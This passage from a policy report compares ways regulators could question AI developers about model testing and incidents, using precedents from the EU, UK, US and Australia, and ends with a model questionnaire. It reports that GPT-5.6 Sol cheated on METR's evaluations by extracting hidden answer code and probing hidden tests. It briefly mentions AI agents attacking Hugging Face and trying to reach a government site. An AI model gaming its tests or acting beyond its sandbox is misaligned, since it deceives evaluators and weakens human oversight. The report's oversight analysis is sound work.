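The proposal closest to a power to question developers comes from negotiations between Cruz, Senate Majority Leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. They discussed letting the commerce secretary request proof that developers take reasonable precautions, and send government auditors to test their products, according to a Reuters report carried by Ya Libnan, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). The secretary could request this proof from every large developer and compare what they provide. In September, Reuters could not establish what would count as "reasonable", and Trump suggested that he would not sign new AI rules.

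In the House, Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act has the heaviest penalties, up to $2 million a day, and $20 million for defying an emergency order to slow or stop a system. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers only incidents that happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" and in a system offered to others. It would not have covered the Hugging Face attack that prompted it, which began in a test of a model that OpenAI had not released.

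The FRONTIER Act would require developers to submit to review by independent verification organisations, as Saxena (2026) explains in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. As introduced, the bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which could reduce the information state officials receive. In November its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, outlined a version that would keep state laws that protect the public better than the federal law does. If the federal law set only a minimum, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline.

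These bills will lapse unless Congress passes them by early January 2027, and Democrats will then control both chambers. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, is likely to be its next chair. Her October 2026 framework would require developers to give testers and auditors the access they need to investigate serious incidents, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. Trump could still veto a bill based on it.

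### Arrangements that depend on consent

The White House relies on developers' agreement. Semafor reported that an executive order of June 2026 suggests developers share new models with the government for a 30-day review before release. In August five Democratic senators complained that nobody outside the administration knew the standards behind this oversight (Senator Warner's office, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). They warned in their letter that customers might turn to Chinese models if a "black-box" process could suddenly cut off access to American ones (Senator Schiff's office, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). An inquiry with published questions would at least let developers and customers see what officials want to know.

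On 29 September Trump and technology executives signed an accord that makes each company responsible for developing its own technology safely. It calls for internal controls with internal and external review, and says that laws may follow "over time", Bennett and Mollenkamp reported. The accord does not require companies to answer officials' questions, although the FTC might treat a broken promise as deceptive.

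A notification requirement from the Super Intelligence Force has the same limit. A president can order federal agencies to collect incident reports, but needs a statute to punish a private company that doesn't send one. The Defense Production Act might be that statute, at least for incidents that bear on national defence. Without a statute, the Force would depend on companies wanting to stay on good terms with the White House. That is a strong incentive to cooperate, but the Force could not penalise an incomplete report.

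The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has the technical expertise to test models before release, but it does so only by agreement with their developers. It has no statutory right to a model, to the developer's own test results or to an explanation of a release decision. The government said in 2024 that it would set requirements for the developers of the most powerful models, but Parliament has passed no such law. AISI therefore had no legal power to insist on a proper test when it could not adequately test GPT-5.5's final safeguards.

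Consent may make developers more open with AISI than with an enforcement agency, but AISI can examine only the developers that agree, and only on the questions they accept.

Other British regulators can compel answers within their own fields. The Competition and Markets Authority can do so in a market study, the Information Commissioner on personal data, and Ofcom on online services under the Online Safety Act. An inquiry into how developers isolate their test environments does not clearly fall within any of these fields. The UK would need a new law to run one, or AISI would have to ask developers to answer voluntarily.

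### Inquiries by legislators

A legislature can often ask questions that no regulator is allowed to ask. The US Congress can investigate any subject on which it could pass a law, so a committee can ask about unreleased models, internal dissent and evaluators' contracts in the same hearing. The committee does not need to suspect a violation and is not bound by the Paperwork Reduction Act's limits. Committees can also publish what they receive, which makes companies wary of giving them trade secrets.

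In the US Congress, the power to compel answers belongs mainly to committees. A company faces no penalty for ignoring a letter from an individual senator. A committee can issue a subpoena, and a witness who defies it risks prosecution for contempt if the chamber votes for it and the Justice Department brings the case. A deliberately false answer in a committee's investigation can also be a crime, even if the company answered voluntarily.

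Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an investigation into OpenAI in September 2026 over the Hugging Face attack, according to Business Standard's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation but Trump, Congress are not rushing* (2026). It covers only OpenAI, so it allows no comparison with rivals. No answers from OpenAI are known to have become public through it, though the company's own report and METR's had already described the attack in August. Hawley has also called for mandatory testing of models before deployment. When Democrats take control of the Senate in January, he will lose any subpoena power he has as a chair and would need their support to compel evidence after that.

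Schatz and Britt had earlier used a format closer to a cross-developer inquiry. They wrote to OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and two makers of companion chatbots, Luka and Character.AI, asking all eight to commit to timely and consistent disclosures about their models, according to *Schatz, Britt, Colleagues Press AI Companies*, from Schatz's office. Coons and Lankford also signed the letters, according to Britt's office. The same four senators then wrote the disclosure bill of September 2026, so they had evidently concluded that voluntary commitments were not enough, whatever the companies replied.

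Australia's parliament held a hearing on 6 October 2026. The New Indian Express' *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet* reported that OpenAI had acknowledged in late September that its agents tried to access an Australian government site. Australian parliamentary committees can generally summon witnesses and demand documents, and Parliament can punish a refusal as contempt. Parliament can enforce this against a company's staff in Sydney, but it would be hard to enforce against an engineer in San Francisco who ran the test. The hearing is not known to have produced internal test records. To get them, a committee would need OpenAI's cooperation or help from an American authority that could compel the company to hand them over.

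## Inquiry models from other regulated sectors

Regulators of retail, banking, cars and social media have for years required whole groups of companies to answer questions. Most of the AI laws are too new to have a record, so these regulators' experience is a better guide to how long such inquiries take and whether companies change afterwards.

### Competition: sector inquiries and market studies

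Article 17 of Regulation 1/2003, the EU's main procedural law on competition, lets the European Commission study a whole sector of the economy or one type of agreement across several sectors. The Commission needs signs that competition may be restricted, such as prices that hardly move, but doesn't have to suspect any particular company. It used this power on 6 May 2015 to open an inquiry into e-commerce.

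The European Commission says officials gathered evidence from nearly 1,900 companies that sold goods or digital content online and analysed about 8,000 distribution contracts. Simmons & Simmons' *European Commission publishes Final Report on e-commerce Sector Inquiry* (2017) reports that they used questionnaires. Plesner's *The Commission publishes report on e-commerce* (2017) lists the topics covered, including restrictions on prices, bans on selling through online marketplaces, and rules that a retailer must also run a physical shop. The contracts were valuable because the companies had written them to run their business, long before any official asked to see them. In an AI inquiry, a developer's contract with an external evaluator would have the same advantage over a description of the evaluation.

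Under the regulation (EUR-Lex, 2009), the Commission can fine a company up to 1% of its annual turnover for giving a misleading answer. If the Commission has issued a formal decision, it can also fine a company for not answering and add up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay. Breaking the competition rules can cost up to 10% of turnover, so a guilty company may risk less by hiding evidence than by handing it over. The AI Act weakens the incentive to hide evidence by setting the same 3% ceiling on fines for a bad answer as for a breach of the testing duties.

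The inquiry took two years. The Commission published its first findings in March 2016, on "geo-blocking", in which a seller refuses customers because of where they live. A preliminary report followed in September 2016, and 66 interested parties commented on it. In its final report of 10 May 2017, the Commission found that almost 60% of the digital content providers surveyed had agreed with copyright holders to geo-block. It did not declare these agreements illegal, because it has to judge each case separately.

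The Commission acted before publishing its final report. It proposed a law against unjustified geo-blocking in May 2016, two months after the first findings. In February 2017 it opened investigations into consumer electronics, hotel prices and video games sold on the Steam platform. The video game case ended with fines in January 2021, more than five years after the inquiry began. Some companies changed sooner, without a case. Cleary Gottlieb (2017) lists seven that had reviewed their practices, including the clothing chain Mango and the coffee machine maker De'Longhi. The list comes from a press release by the Commission, which had an interest in showing results.

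The UK's market study is similar to the EU's sector inquiry but has a deadline. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) must publish its report within twelve months of publishing a formal notice of the study. Since 2025 it has been able to fine companies up to 1% of their turnover for not answering its questions. It can also follow the study with a longer market investigation, a second stage that the EU's inquiry lacks, and may then order companies to change their conduct.

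In July 2019 the CMA opened a study of online platforms and digital advertising, focused on Google and Facebook. It published the report by its statutory deadline in July 2020 and recommended new rules for the largest platforms. Parliament passed them in May 2024. A statutory deadline can therefore make officials finish a study, but the law they recommend may take several times as long to pass.

### Finance: multi-firm reviews and skilled persons

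The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises tens of thousands of financial firms and can require them to supply any information it reasonably needs for that work, even when it doesn't suspect wrongdoing. In a multi-firm review, FCA staff choose a sample of firms in one line of business, ask them about the same practice, read their documents and often interview their employees.

The FCA's reviews of algorithmic trading are the closest model for an inquiry into AI testing. A trading firm tests a program, someone approves it, and the program then trades on its own, sometimes causing serious damage within minutes. In a 2018 report, the FCA compared how firms define, develop, test and oversee such programs, and gave examples of good and poor practice. In 2025 it reviewed algorithmic trading at firms that trade with their own money.

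If a firm refuses to answer, a court can punish it as if it were in contempt, and knowingly giving the FCA false information is a crime. The FCA can also restrict or withdraw a firm's permission to do business, which is probably why open refusals are rare. A review has no statutory deadline. The published report normally omits firms' names, but the FCA may criticize each firm in the sample privately.

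The FCA expects firms outside the sample to read the report and correct similar weaknesses. This extends the effect of a small review to a whole industry, but the wider effect is hard to measure because nobody publishes a list of the firms that changed. Customers also can't use the report to avoid a badly run firm.

Section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 also lets the FCA require a firm to obtain a report from a "skilled person", usually an accountancy, law or consulting firm. The FCA sets the questions and either approves the expert or appoints one itself, and the firm under review pays. Companies that provide services to that firm must also help the expert. A similar rule for AI would apply to an evaluator such as Irregular, which Article 91 doesn't cover.

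Most skilled-person reports concern one firm, but the FCA can order several at once. In January 2024 it announced that it would use section 166 to examine past commissions on car loans across several lenders. In October 2025, after a Supreme Court ruling on such loans, it proposed an industry-wide compensation scheme. The review contributed to this large change, but the court's ruling means it can't be given sole credit.

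The skilled-person report is attractive for an AI regulator with few technical staff because an expert could spend weeks reading test transcripts at the developer's expense. An independent expert would be hard to find, however. Irregular, for example, works for four developers and would be reviewing its own work if a regulator appointed it to examine their testing.

### Cars: the Standing General Order

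The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can order any person to file reports or answer specific questions about vehicle safety. This power is worded similarly to the FTC's under section 6(b). In June 2021 NHTSA used its power to issue a Standing General Order, which requires named companies to report crashes involving automated driving. A legislature would normally impose a standing reporting duty like this and decide who must report, but here the agency did both.

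NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* reports 106 named companies. The list attached to NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) includes carmakers, robotaxi operators such as Waymo, and suppliers such as Nvidia, Qualcomm and Bosch. The order also covers prototypes on public roads, so a carmaker can't argue, as AI developers in the EU can, that a product still in testing falls outside the law.

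The order covers two kinds of technology. "Level 2" driver assistance controls both steering and speed, but the driver must pay attention throughout. An automated driving system does all of the driving, at least under some conditions. A crash is reportable only if the system was engaged at some point between 30 seconds before the impact and the end of the crash.

| Result of the crash | Level 2 assistance | Automated driving system |
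|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, air bag deployment, or a pedestrian or cyclist struck | Report within 5 days | Report within 5 days |
| Vehicle towed away | No report for this alone | Report within 5 days |
| Property damage above $1,000 | No report for this alone | Report by the 15th of the next month |
| Less damage, but the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | No report | Report by the 15th of the next month |

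The five days start when the company receives notice of the crash, and a news story or an unverified complaint counts as notice. It can't wait to report until it has investigated whether the allegation is true. A company that reports late or falsely faces a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

NHTSA loosened the order in 2025. It dropped the one-day deadline for reporting the worst crashes, which had forced companies to keep staff available at weekends even though NHTSA often didn't follow up for several days. It also stopped requiring several companies to report the same crash unless they had different information. The agency now expects about 9,574 reports a year and estimates that companies will spend 19,208 hours on them, down from 31,319.

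Companies no longer have to file a monthly statement when they have no crashes to report, so an official who receives nothing can't tell whether a company had no crashes or failed to report one.

The current order lasts three years. NHTSA plans to make it a permanent regulation, according to its *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). That notice was part of the White House clearance process that the FTC avoids by questioning fewer than ten companies. NHTSA asked for comments in March 2026 and again in May. It received fourteen in the first round and kept the order as it was. A US agency can therefore question more than a hundred companies regularly if it goes through clearance, and under a standing order one clearance covers three years of reports.

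### Why crash counts cannot rank companies

NHTSA publishes the reports every month and names the companies. By August 2025, Tesla accounted for 2,308 of the more than 2,600 Level 2 crashes reported since 2021, according to heise online's *US authority investigates*. That share, nearly nine in ten, doesn't show that Tesla's system is the most dangerous.

Tesla is the largest maker of such cars in the US. Companies don't have to report how many vehicles they have on the road or how far those vehicles drive. Suppose one company reports 100 crashes over 50 million miles and another reports 10 over one million. The second company's crash rate is five times the first's, even though it reported a tenth as many crashes.

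Companies also differ in how many of their cars' crashes they learn about. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that some cars send data to the manufacturer almost immediately after a crash, while other manufacturers may learn of a crash only if the owner complains, and so may report fewer crashes.

Incident counts from AI developers need a denominator for the same reason. Anthropic's three cases came from more than 141,000 test runs. Another developer that reports one case may have safer tests, or may have reviewed only 5,000 runs. An inquiry should ask each developer how many runs it carried out, how many it checked, and how many incidents it found.

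The counts are still useful for deciding what to investigate. NHTSA describes the order as an early-warning mechanism and says that Level 2 reports have informed numerous investigations. In September 2025, the agency demanded that Tesla explain why it had filed many reports several months after the crashes and say whether it had left out others (NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025)).

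The best-known case is Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. In October 2023 one of its driverless cars dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet, and two of the company's reports omitted the dragging. NHTSA discovered the omission when it watched a video it had requested from the company. Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million and to report its mileage and number of vehicles, the figures missing from the general order. Fortune (2024) reported that Cruise had already recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software.

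### Online services: Australia's transparency notices

Australia's eSafety Commissioner regulates online safety under a 2021 law. The government publishes "Basic Online Safety Expectations" for online services. A company can't be fined merely for falling short of them, but it must report how it meets them if the commissioner sends it a notice. The commissioner can require a single report or regular ones, and can publish summaries of the answers. A company that doesn't comply with a notice faces civil penalties.

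On 16 October 2025 the commissioner sent notices to four providers of companion chatbots, Character.AI, Chai, Chub AI and Nomi's maker Glimpse.AI. According to eSafety, they had to explain how they protected children from sexually explicit conversations and from content about suicide and self-harm, among other harms. All four answered for the same period, July to September 2025, according to eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*. Asking about a period that has already ended keeps a company from improving its safeguards after the notice arrives and describing only the improved version.

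In March 2026, five months after the notices, the commissioner published a report that named the companies. By then Character.AI had introduced age checks for Australians and removed the chat function for under-18s, and Chub AI had withdrawn from Australia. eSafety reported that Chai had started charging for access to its companions and that Nomi had promised further age checks.

The notices were probably only one cause of these changes. Character.AI was also facing lawsuits in the US and had received the FTC's order on companion chatbots a month earlier. Australia was also introducing enforceable codes for such services, with penalties of up to A$49.5 million. Still, the commissioner, who had asked four companies about a narrow subject and a three-month period, published findings within five months. The FTC's study covers more and larger companies and has no known findings yet.

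An earlier notice led to a long dispute with X, then called Twitter. In February 2023 the commissioner asked X, Google, TikTok, Twitch and Discord how they dealt with child sexual abuse material. The commissioner formally warned Google for giving generic answers to specific questions. According to the commissioner, X left some questions blank and gave incomplete or inaccurate answers to others. In October 2023 the commissioner imposed a penalty of A$610,500 on X, which refused to pay.

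X argued in court that the notice was addressed to Twitter, Inc., which had ceased to exist in March 2023 when it merged into X Corp. The Federal Court rejected this argument in October 2024, and three appeal judges rejected it again in July 2025. By then, X had spent more than two years disputing whether it had to answer. The commissioner was still able to publish the other companies' answers in October 2023 and identify the questions X had left blank. AI companies also merge and reorganise, so a law on AI inquiries should state that a successor company inherits the duty to answer.

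### Which features carry over to AI testing

The e-commerce inquiry could describe typical conduct because it covered nearly 1,900 companies. The Commission's 2026 safety questions went to about ten developers, so percentages add little and one refusal removes about a tenth of the evidence. But officials can read every contract and test plan from a group that small, so the FCA's detailed comparison suits it better than a statistical survey. Leaving out names would protect developers less than it protects trading firms, because readers could often guess which company a description fits.

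A second difficulty is that AI testing has no settled measure of safety. NHTSA explains that US carmakers must certify that their vehicles meet performance standards set in advance, but there is no equivalent standard for deciding whether an AI model is safe to release. NHTSA's reporting rules don't depend on such a standard, because officials can recognise that an automated car has hit a cyclist without knowing how safe the car should be. NHTSA defined "crash" broadly and objectively so that companies would have few judgement calls to make.

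An AI regulator could choose equally observable events, such as a model connecting without permission to a computer outside its test environment. Such a trigger should not depend on damage. In 2026 NHTSA declined to require reports of near misses because of the extra work, a reasonable choice for an agency that already receives thousands of crash reports. But AI developers have had few incidents with known harm, so a regulator that waited for harm would learn little about their tests.

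The FCA's method also works without a precise measure. Financial rules often require only "adequate" or "effective" controls, and examples of good and poor practice help firms understand what those terms mean. But a US federal agency would have no such general rules to interpret for AI testing.

A harder problem to overcome is that AI developers generally need no licence to train a model or let their own staff use it. After the Cruise crash, California's Department of Motor Vehicles revoked the company's licence to carry passengers without a driver, and Cruise suspended driverless operations across the country. That mattered far more to the company than the $1.5 million penalty. Banks answer the FCA partly because they too could lose their licence. The Commission can keep an AI model off the EU market in urgent cases, but this does little to stop internal deployment elsewhere. An AI inquiry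 therefore depends more on fines for bad answers, which have to be large enough to matter to a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

### Inquiry length and the pace of releases

Epoch AI found that between February 2024 and June 2026, the leading AI model held its lead for a median of about seven weeks. The table shows the length of several inquiries divided by that figure.

| Inquiry | Time until findings | Number of seven-week leads |
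|---|---|---|
| EU e-commerce inquiry | 24 months | 15 |
| UK study of digital advertising | 12 months | 7 |
| eSafety notices to AI companions | About 5 months | 3 |
| AI Office's first requests | Still analysing answers after 11 weeks | More than 1 |
| Serious crash under the US order | 5 days for each report | Less than 1 |

The comparison is rough because half the leads lasted longer than the median, and a new leader doesn't replace every other company's model. Even so, the leading model would probably change several times during a twelve-month study.

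Supporters of inquiries can reply that officials should study a developer's process rather than one model, since parts of the process may outlast several models. For example, the FCA was able to re-examine how firms tested trading algorithms after seven years, even though the firms had replaced many of the programs.

The reply is weaker when the question is whether a process is good enough. A flawed test environment may contain a model that can't find the flaw but fail to contain the next model, even though the developer followed the same procedure both times. Twenty days of external testing may be enough for a chatbot but too few for an agent that can work alone for days. Developers also change their processes. The Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that the largest developers had weakened key safety commitments, so a description of their frameworks written a year earlier would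 already have been partly wrong.

Officials also can't examine a process without examining particular models. A written policy may require an evaluator's approval before every release, but only the release records show whether staff waited for it. Officials could ask each developer for the records of its last three releases and of one model it used only internally. If a developer released another model before the inquiry ended, officials could ask how its procedure had changed since the previous release instead of starting again.

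A regulator needs answers about containment and dangerous capabilities sooner than it could get them from a study. It could copy NHTSA by requiring a short report within days of each incident, and could also require one whenever a developer starts using a more capable model internally. It could run the slower comparison of developers at the same time and publish urgent findings early, as the European Commission did with geo-blocking ten months into its e-commerce inquiry.

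## Writing questions whose answers can be compared

Officials can compare developers only if the developers report on the same things. Suppose a regulator asks ten companies, "How do you test a model before release?" One company will describe only its flagship models, and another will include every update. Some will report what their policy requires, and others what their staff did last time. Even if all ten answer honestly, officials could learn very little about which companies test more.

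Officials can avoid much of this by deciding in advance which models to count, over what period and for which companies, and by defining the terms and specifying the form of the answers.

### What to count

A count of releases would miss internal deployments and updates to existing models. If the company decides which updates matter, it can leave the others out of the count. METR judged OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be a "low-risk incremental improvement" on earlier models after testing it, but another developer could use the same label as a reason to skip the tests.

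Definitions based on dated events leave companies less room to interpret the same question differently. A regulator could define a release as the first day on which anyone outside the company, other than an evaluator, can use a new model. A major update would be a further-trained version of a model already in use, or a change that gives the model new tools or weaker safeguards. An internal deployment would begin on the first day that staff or systems use a model for work other than testing it. Companies would list each version on its own line, with both the internal deployment date and the release date if staff used it before customers did. Officials could compare these dates with the test dates to find any internal use of a model before it was tested.

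These definitions will also catch trivial changes, since a developer may retrain a model slightly every few weeks. Officials can ask for a brief list of every version, then choose a handful, partly at random, for which the company must answer in full. Officials should make that choice because a company would pick the releases with the best paperwork.

The period the questions cover should include several releases and end before the questions go out. The three months that Australia's eSafety Commissioner used for companion chatbots might contain only one release by an AI developer, or none. Twelve months would be safer. Officials should include every model that went into use during the period and all of its tests, even those run before the period began. Otherwise a model released just after the period began would seem to have had almost no testing.

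A written criterion for choosing recipients, such as every developer above a certain training scale that offers a model in the country, protects the regulator against charges of favouritism and prevents a bias in the results. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared only the reports of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, partly because some other companies had published too little to compare. That was reasonable for a study of published documents, but a regulator that chose its recipients the same way would overestimate how much testing the industry does. In the US, the limit on identical questions may force officials to leave some developers out, and they should then say which ones and why.

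### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, a regulator asks developers A and B how many of their models had external tests before going into use. Each company first answers for its flagship releases, using its own definition of "flagship". Officials then apply a common definition that also includes major updates and internal deployments.

| Models with external tests | Developer A | Developer B |
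|---|---|---|
| Flagship releases, as the company counts them | 5 of 5 (100%) | 4 of 6 (67%) |
| Updates and internal deployments | 0 of 7 | 0 of 1 |
| All of these together | 5 of 12 (42%) | 4 of 7 (57%) |

Developer A drops from a perfect record to second place, although neither company's first answer was false. A used external evaluators for every model it launched with publicity, but for none of the seven it deployed without publicity.

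The new ranking has weaknesses too. If B had tested one fewer model, its result would be 3 of 7, or 43%, almost the same as A's. With numbers this small, officials should publish the counts next to the percentages. A may also have split its work into many small updates while B saved its changes for a few large ones, which would make A look worse even if its models were no riskier. The middle row is therefore more informative than the total, because officials can see from it that they should ask A what was in those seven versions.

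### Definitions and forms of answer

When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, it wrote that it had put the models through "our most extensive evaluation period yet". That could mean more days, more testers or more computing power. A regulator can measure the first by asking how many working days passed between an evaluator receiving a specified version and the release decision. The decision is a better end point than the launch because tests that finish after the decision can't have influenced it.

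Writers of reporting standards also face the problem of vague questions. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for how developers report tests of chemical and biological capabilities. They avoided questions such as whether a report describes how the test was developed, because almost any paragraph would qualify. They preferred to ask whether the report states the question-writers' experience in the field, or whether someone independent reviewed the answer key, because a company can't answer those questions with general remarks about its commitment to quality.

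Most answers should be dates, numbers, or choices from a fixed list. The list should have separate entries for "none", "not recorded" and "does not apply". If a company leaves the box for exceptions blank, officials can't tell whether it granted no exceptions or kept no record of them. Test scores need a margin of error. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's industry department, gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, so another model that scores 87 may be no better.

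Even with fixed categories, the officials who read the answers have to use some judgement. Reed and colleagues graded whether each report satisfied, partially satisfied or did not satisfy STREAM's criteria, and found some subjectivity unavoidable. For most of the tests, two of them graded independently, then all three discussed the disagreements and settled a few by majority vote. They then sent each company their assessment of its report for comment. A regulator could use this procedure for any answer that is not just a number.

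### Asking for records made at the time

If officials ask a company in December why it released a model in June, the people answering will know how the release turned out. They may sincerely remember a doubtful decision as an easy one. A dated test plan or the memo that went to the decision-makers is more reliable because it was written before anyone knew the outcome. The company should attach these records as they stood at the time, and write new text only to explain them.

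Careful evaluators keep much of this material anyway. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide by public bodies from nine countries and the EU, recommends keeping full logs of the model's inputs and outputs. It also recommends recording the model version, the settings and the exact version of the test code, labelling each run as debugging, development or final, and noting which settings were tried and discarded, and why. A developer that works this way can largely answer a request for records by copying files.

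Little of this is public. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models and checked whether each came with the basic information needed to repeat the test. At least one item was missing for 96.5% of the distinct combinations of model, test and metric. The item most often missing was the maximum length of the model's answers. For the 180 pairs of model and test where both the developer and an outsider had published results, outsiders supplied 16.6% of the basic items on average, and developers supplied none.

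Those figures describe what companies publish, and their internal files may be much better. But the figures show why a regulator can't build a comparison from public scores. In 94 of the 181 cases where at least two organisations had reported the same metric for the same model and test, the scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold. Some of those differences could be due to chance, because the threshold doesn't account for random variation.

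### What the reporting standards require

Regulators can draw on existing proposals when writing their questions, but there is no agreed standard to adopt. NIST, the US standards agency, wrote in January 2026 that consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI tests were "only beginning to emerge" (*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*). Its draft guide is voluntary. *EvalCards* (2025) also proposes a standard format.

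STREAM is especially useful to a regulator because it covers the deployment decision as well as the test. Under its 28 criteria, a report should state the exact model version tested, which safeguards were on, and how the testers drew out the model's abilities. It should also state how much time the company allowed for interpreting the results before deployment, and describe any notable disagreement about what they meant.

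Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to three reports from spring 2025. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met fully or in part by at least one report, and seven were met by none. No report contained an example question from a test, full details of how the testers drew out the model's abilities, or a concrete statement of what result would have disproved the company's conclusion. The reports are old by industry standards, but they were among the most detailed of their time.

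ISED recommends a shorter list of contents that suits any kind of test: the test's purpose, the method, the model and settings, the limits of the results, and any conflict of interest. Conflicts of interest matter for external evaluators, who may depend on the developer for their next contract.

None of these standards measures safety. McCaslin and colleagues point out that a report can satisfy STREAM even if its tests are badly flawed, as long as it gives readers enough information to notice the flaws. Likewise, a developer can fully answer a questionnaire even if the safety practices it describes are badly flawed.

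### How far results vary with the set-up

A question about test scores needs more detail than a question about dates, because the same model can get very different scores, depending partly on how many tokens (pieces of text) testers let it read and write. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AISI, estimated the length of hacking task that models could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For the leading models, this rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours when the token budget increased from 2.5 million to 50 million. No model with a budget below 30 million tokens finished one simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours.

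A developer that stops its tests at a low token budget can therefore truthfully report that its model failed. More tokens don't always help, though. On a test of medical conversations, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. AISI recommends reporting scores at several budgets, so readers can see whether the score was still rising when the test ended.

Scores also depend on the scaffold, the program that gives a model its tools and organises its work into steps. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models with three scaffolds on the same office and research tasks. On the harder tasks, the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 28 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 6 for GPT-5.5. One scaffold came with different tools, which may explain part of these gaps. The 28-point gap excludes attempts that crashed because of a software fault. When Starace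 counted those as failures, the gap fell to 14 points.

Even the format of a test's questions can hide progress. OpenAI tested its o1 and o3 models on multiple-choice questions about problems in virology laboratories. Each question had one correct choice, and both models scored 59%. SecureBio, which created the test, later required the models to find every correct choice, and Reed and colleagues report that o3 then scored 44% and o1 35%. An official who saw only OpenAI's result would have concluded that o3, the newer model, was no more capable than o1 in this field.

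Scores on behavioural tests can shift as well. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that one scaffold change lowered a model's score on a truthfulness test by 37.8 points. Starace cites a large study in which scaffolds had only small effects on safety scores when the question format stayed the same, so changes in format may cause many of these shifts.

Differences in set-up would be less of a problem if they changed the models' scores but not their order. The evidence is mixed. A comparison of 33 scaffolds, which Starace also cites, found that the order was stable, but *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (2026) found that the order of four models changed with the token budget. Officials shouldn't assume that a ranking will stay the same when the method changes.

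The network's guide says that evaluators should score all models in the same way but may need different prompts and settings to get the best out of each one. Requiring every developer to use the same scaffold would make the tests uniform but could underestimate some models. A regulator can instead fix the scoring, let developers choose the set-up, and require them to disclose it along with their scores at each budget they tried. If the questionnaire covers only past tests, the regulator won't get scores for any other budgets.

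### METR's three results for one model

In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that shows how much a result can depend on the scoring. METR uses software tasks to estimate a model's "time horizon", the length of task, again measured in human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in that set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it slipped code into its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests contained.

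| How METR scored the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | About 11 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None published |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, for the same model and the same attempts. Scoring cheats as failures may underestimate a model that could have solved the task honestly, while scoring them as successes gives it credit for work it didn't do. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a capable model, which is why that interval is so wide. METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

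The scoring also affects how the model compares with its rivals. With cheating scored as failure, GPT-5.6 Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The 270-hour figure can be meaningfully compared with the published figure for Mythos, which is far lower, only if METR also scored any cheating by Mythos as success.

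If a regulator had asked every developer for its model's time horizon, OpenAI could truthfully have answered either 11 hours or 270 hours, depending on the scoring method. A question about a test result must therefore specify the scoring method, so that the headline numbers are comparable. It must also ask for the outcome of every attempt, with suspected cheating marked, so that officials can recalculate the numbers if they later decide that the method was wrong.

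Even raw results depend partly on judgement, because someone has to decide which attempts were cheating. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test or used a strategy that the task ruled out. It also says that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. Officials therefore also need the developer's definition of cheating, the instructions it gave the model, and transcripts of some attempts that it did not mark as cheating.

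### A model schedule of questions

The following schedule applies to each version the regulator selects from the answer to question 1. A real schedule would begin with the definitions.

| | Question | Form of answer | Record to attach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Which releases, major updates and internal deployments took place in the period? | One line per version, with dates of first internal and outside use | Deployment log |
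| 2 | Which version did you test, and how did it differ from the one you put into use? | Version numbers; differences in training, safeguards and tools | List of checkpoints |
| 3 | When did each test start and end, and when did the results reach the decision-makers? | Dates | Test plan and results memo |
| 4 | How did you try to draw out the model's full ability? | Scaffold, token budgets, attempts per task, safeguards on or off | Settings files, including discarded ones |
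| 5 | What were the results under the attached scoring method, and under your own? | Scores with margins of error | Outcome of every attempt |
| 6 | Which tests did you plan or run but not publish? | List, with a reason for each | Original test plan and its changes |
| 7 | Which external evaluators tested this version, and for how many working days before the release decision? | Names, dates and days | Contracts and access logs |
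| 8 | What could they use, and what limits applied to their work or publications? | Choices from a list, plus explanation | Agreed scope and confidentiality terms |
| 9 | Which thresholds in your safety framework did the model reach? | Reached, not reached or could not rule out | Written judgement, as approved |
| 10 | Which required tests or safeguards did you waive, postpone or replace? | Number, date and approver of each | Approval and reasons |
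| 11 | Who could delay or stop this deployment, and did anyone object, delay or stop it? | Job titles; yes or no for each action; dates | Minutes and written objections |
| 12 | What else influenced the decision? | Up to 1,000 words | Documents the company relied on |

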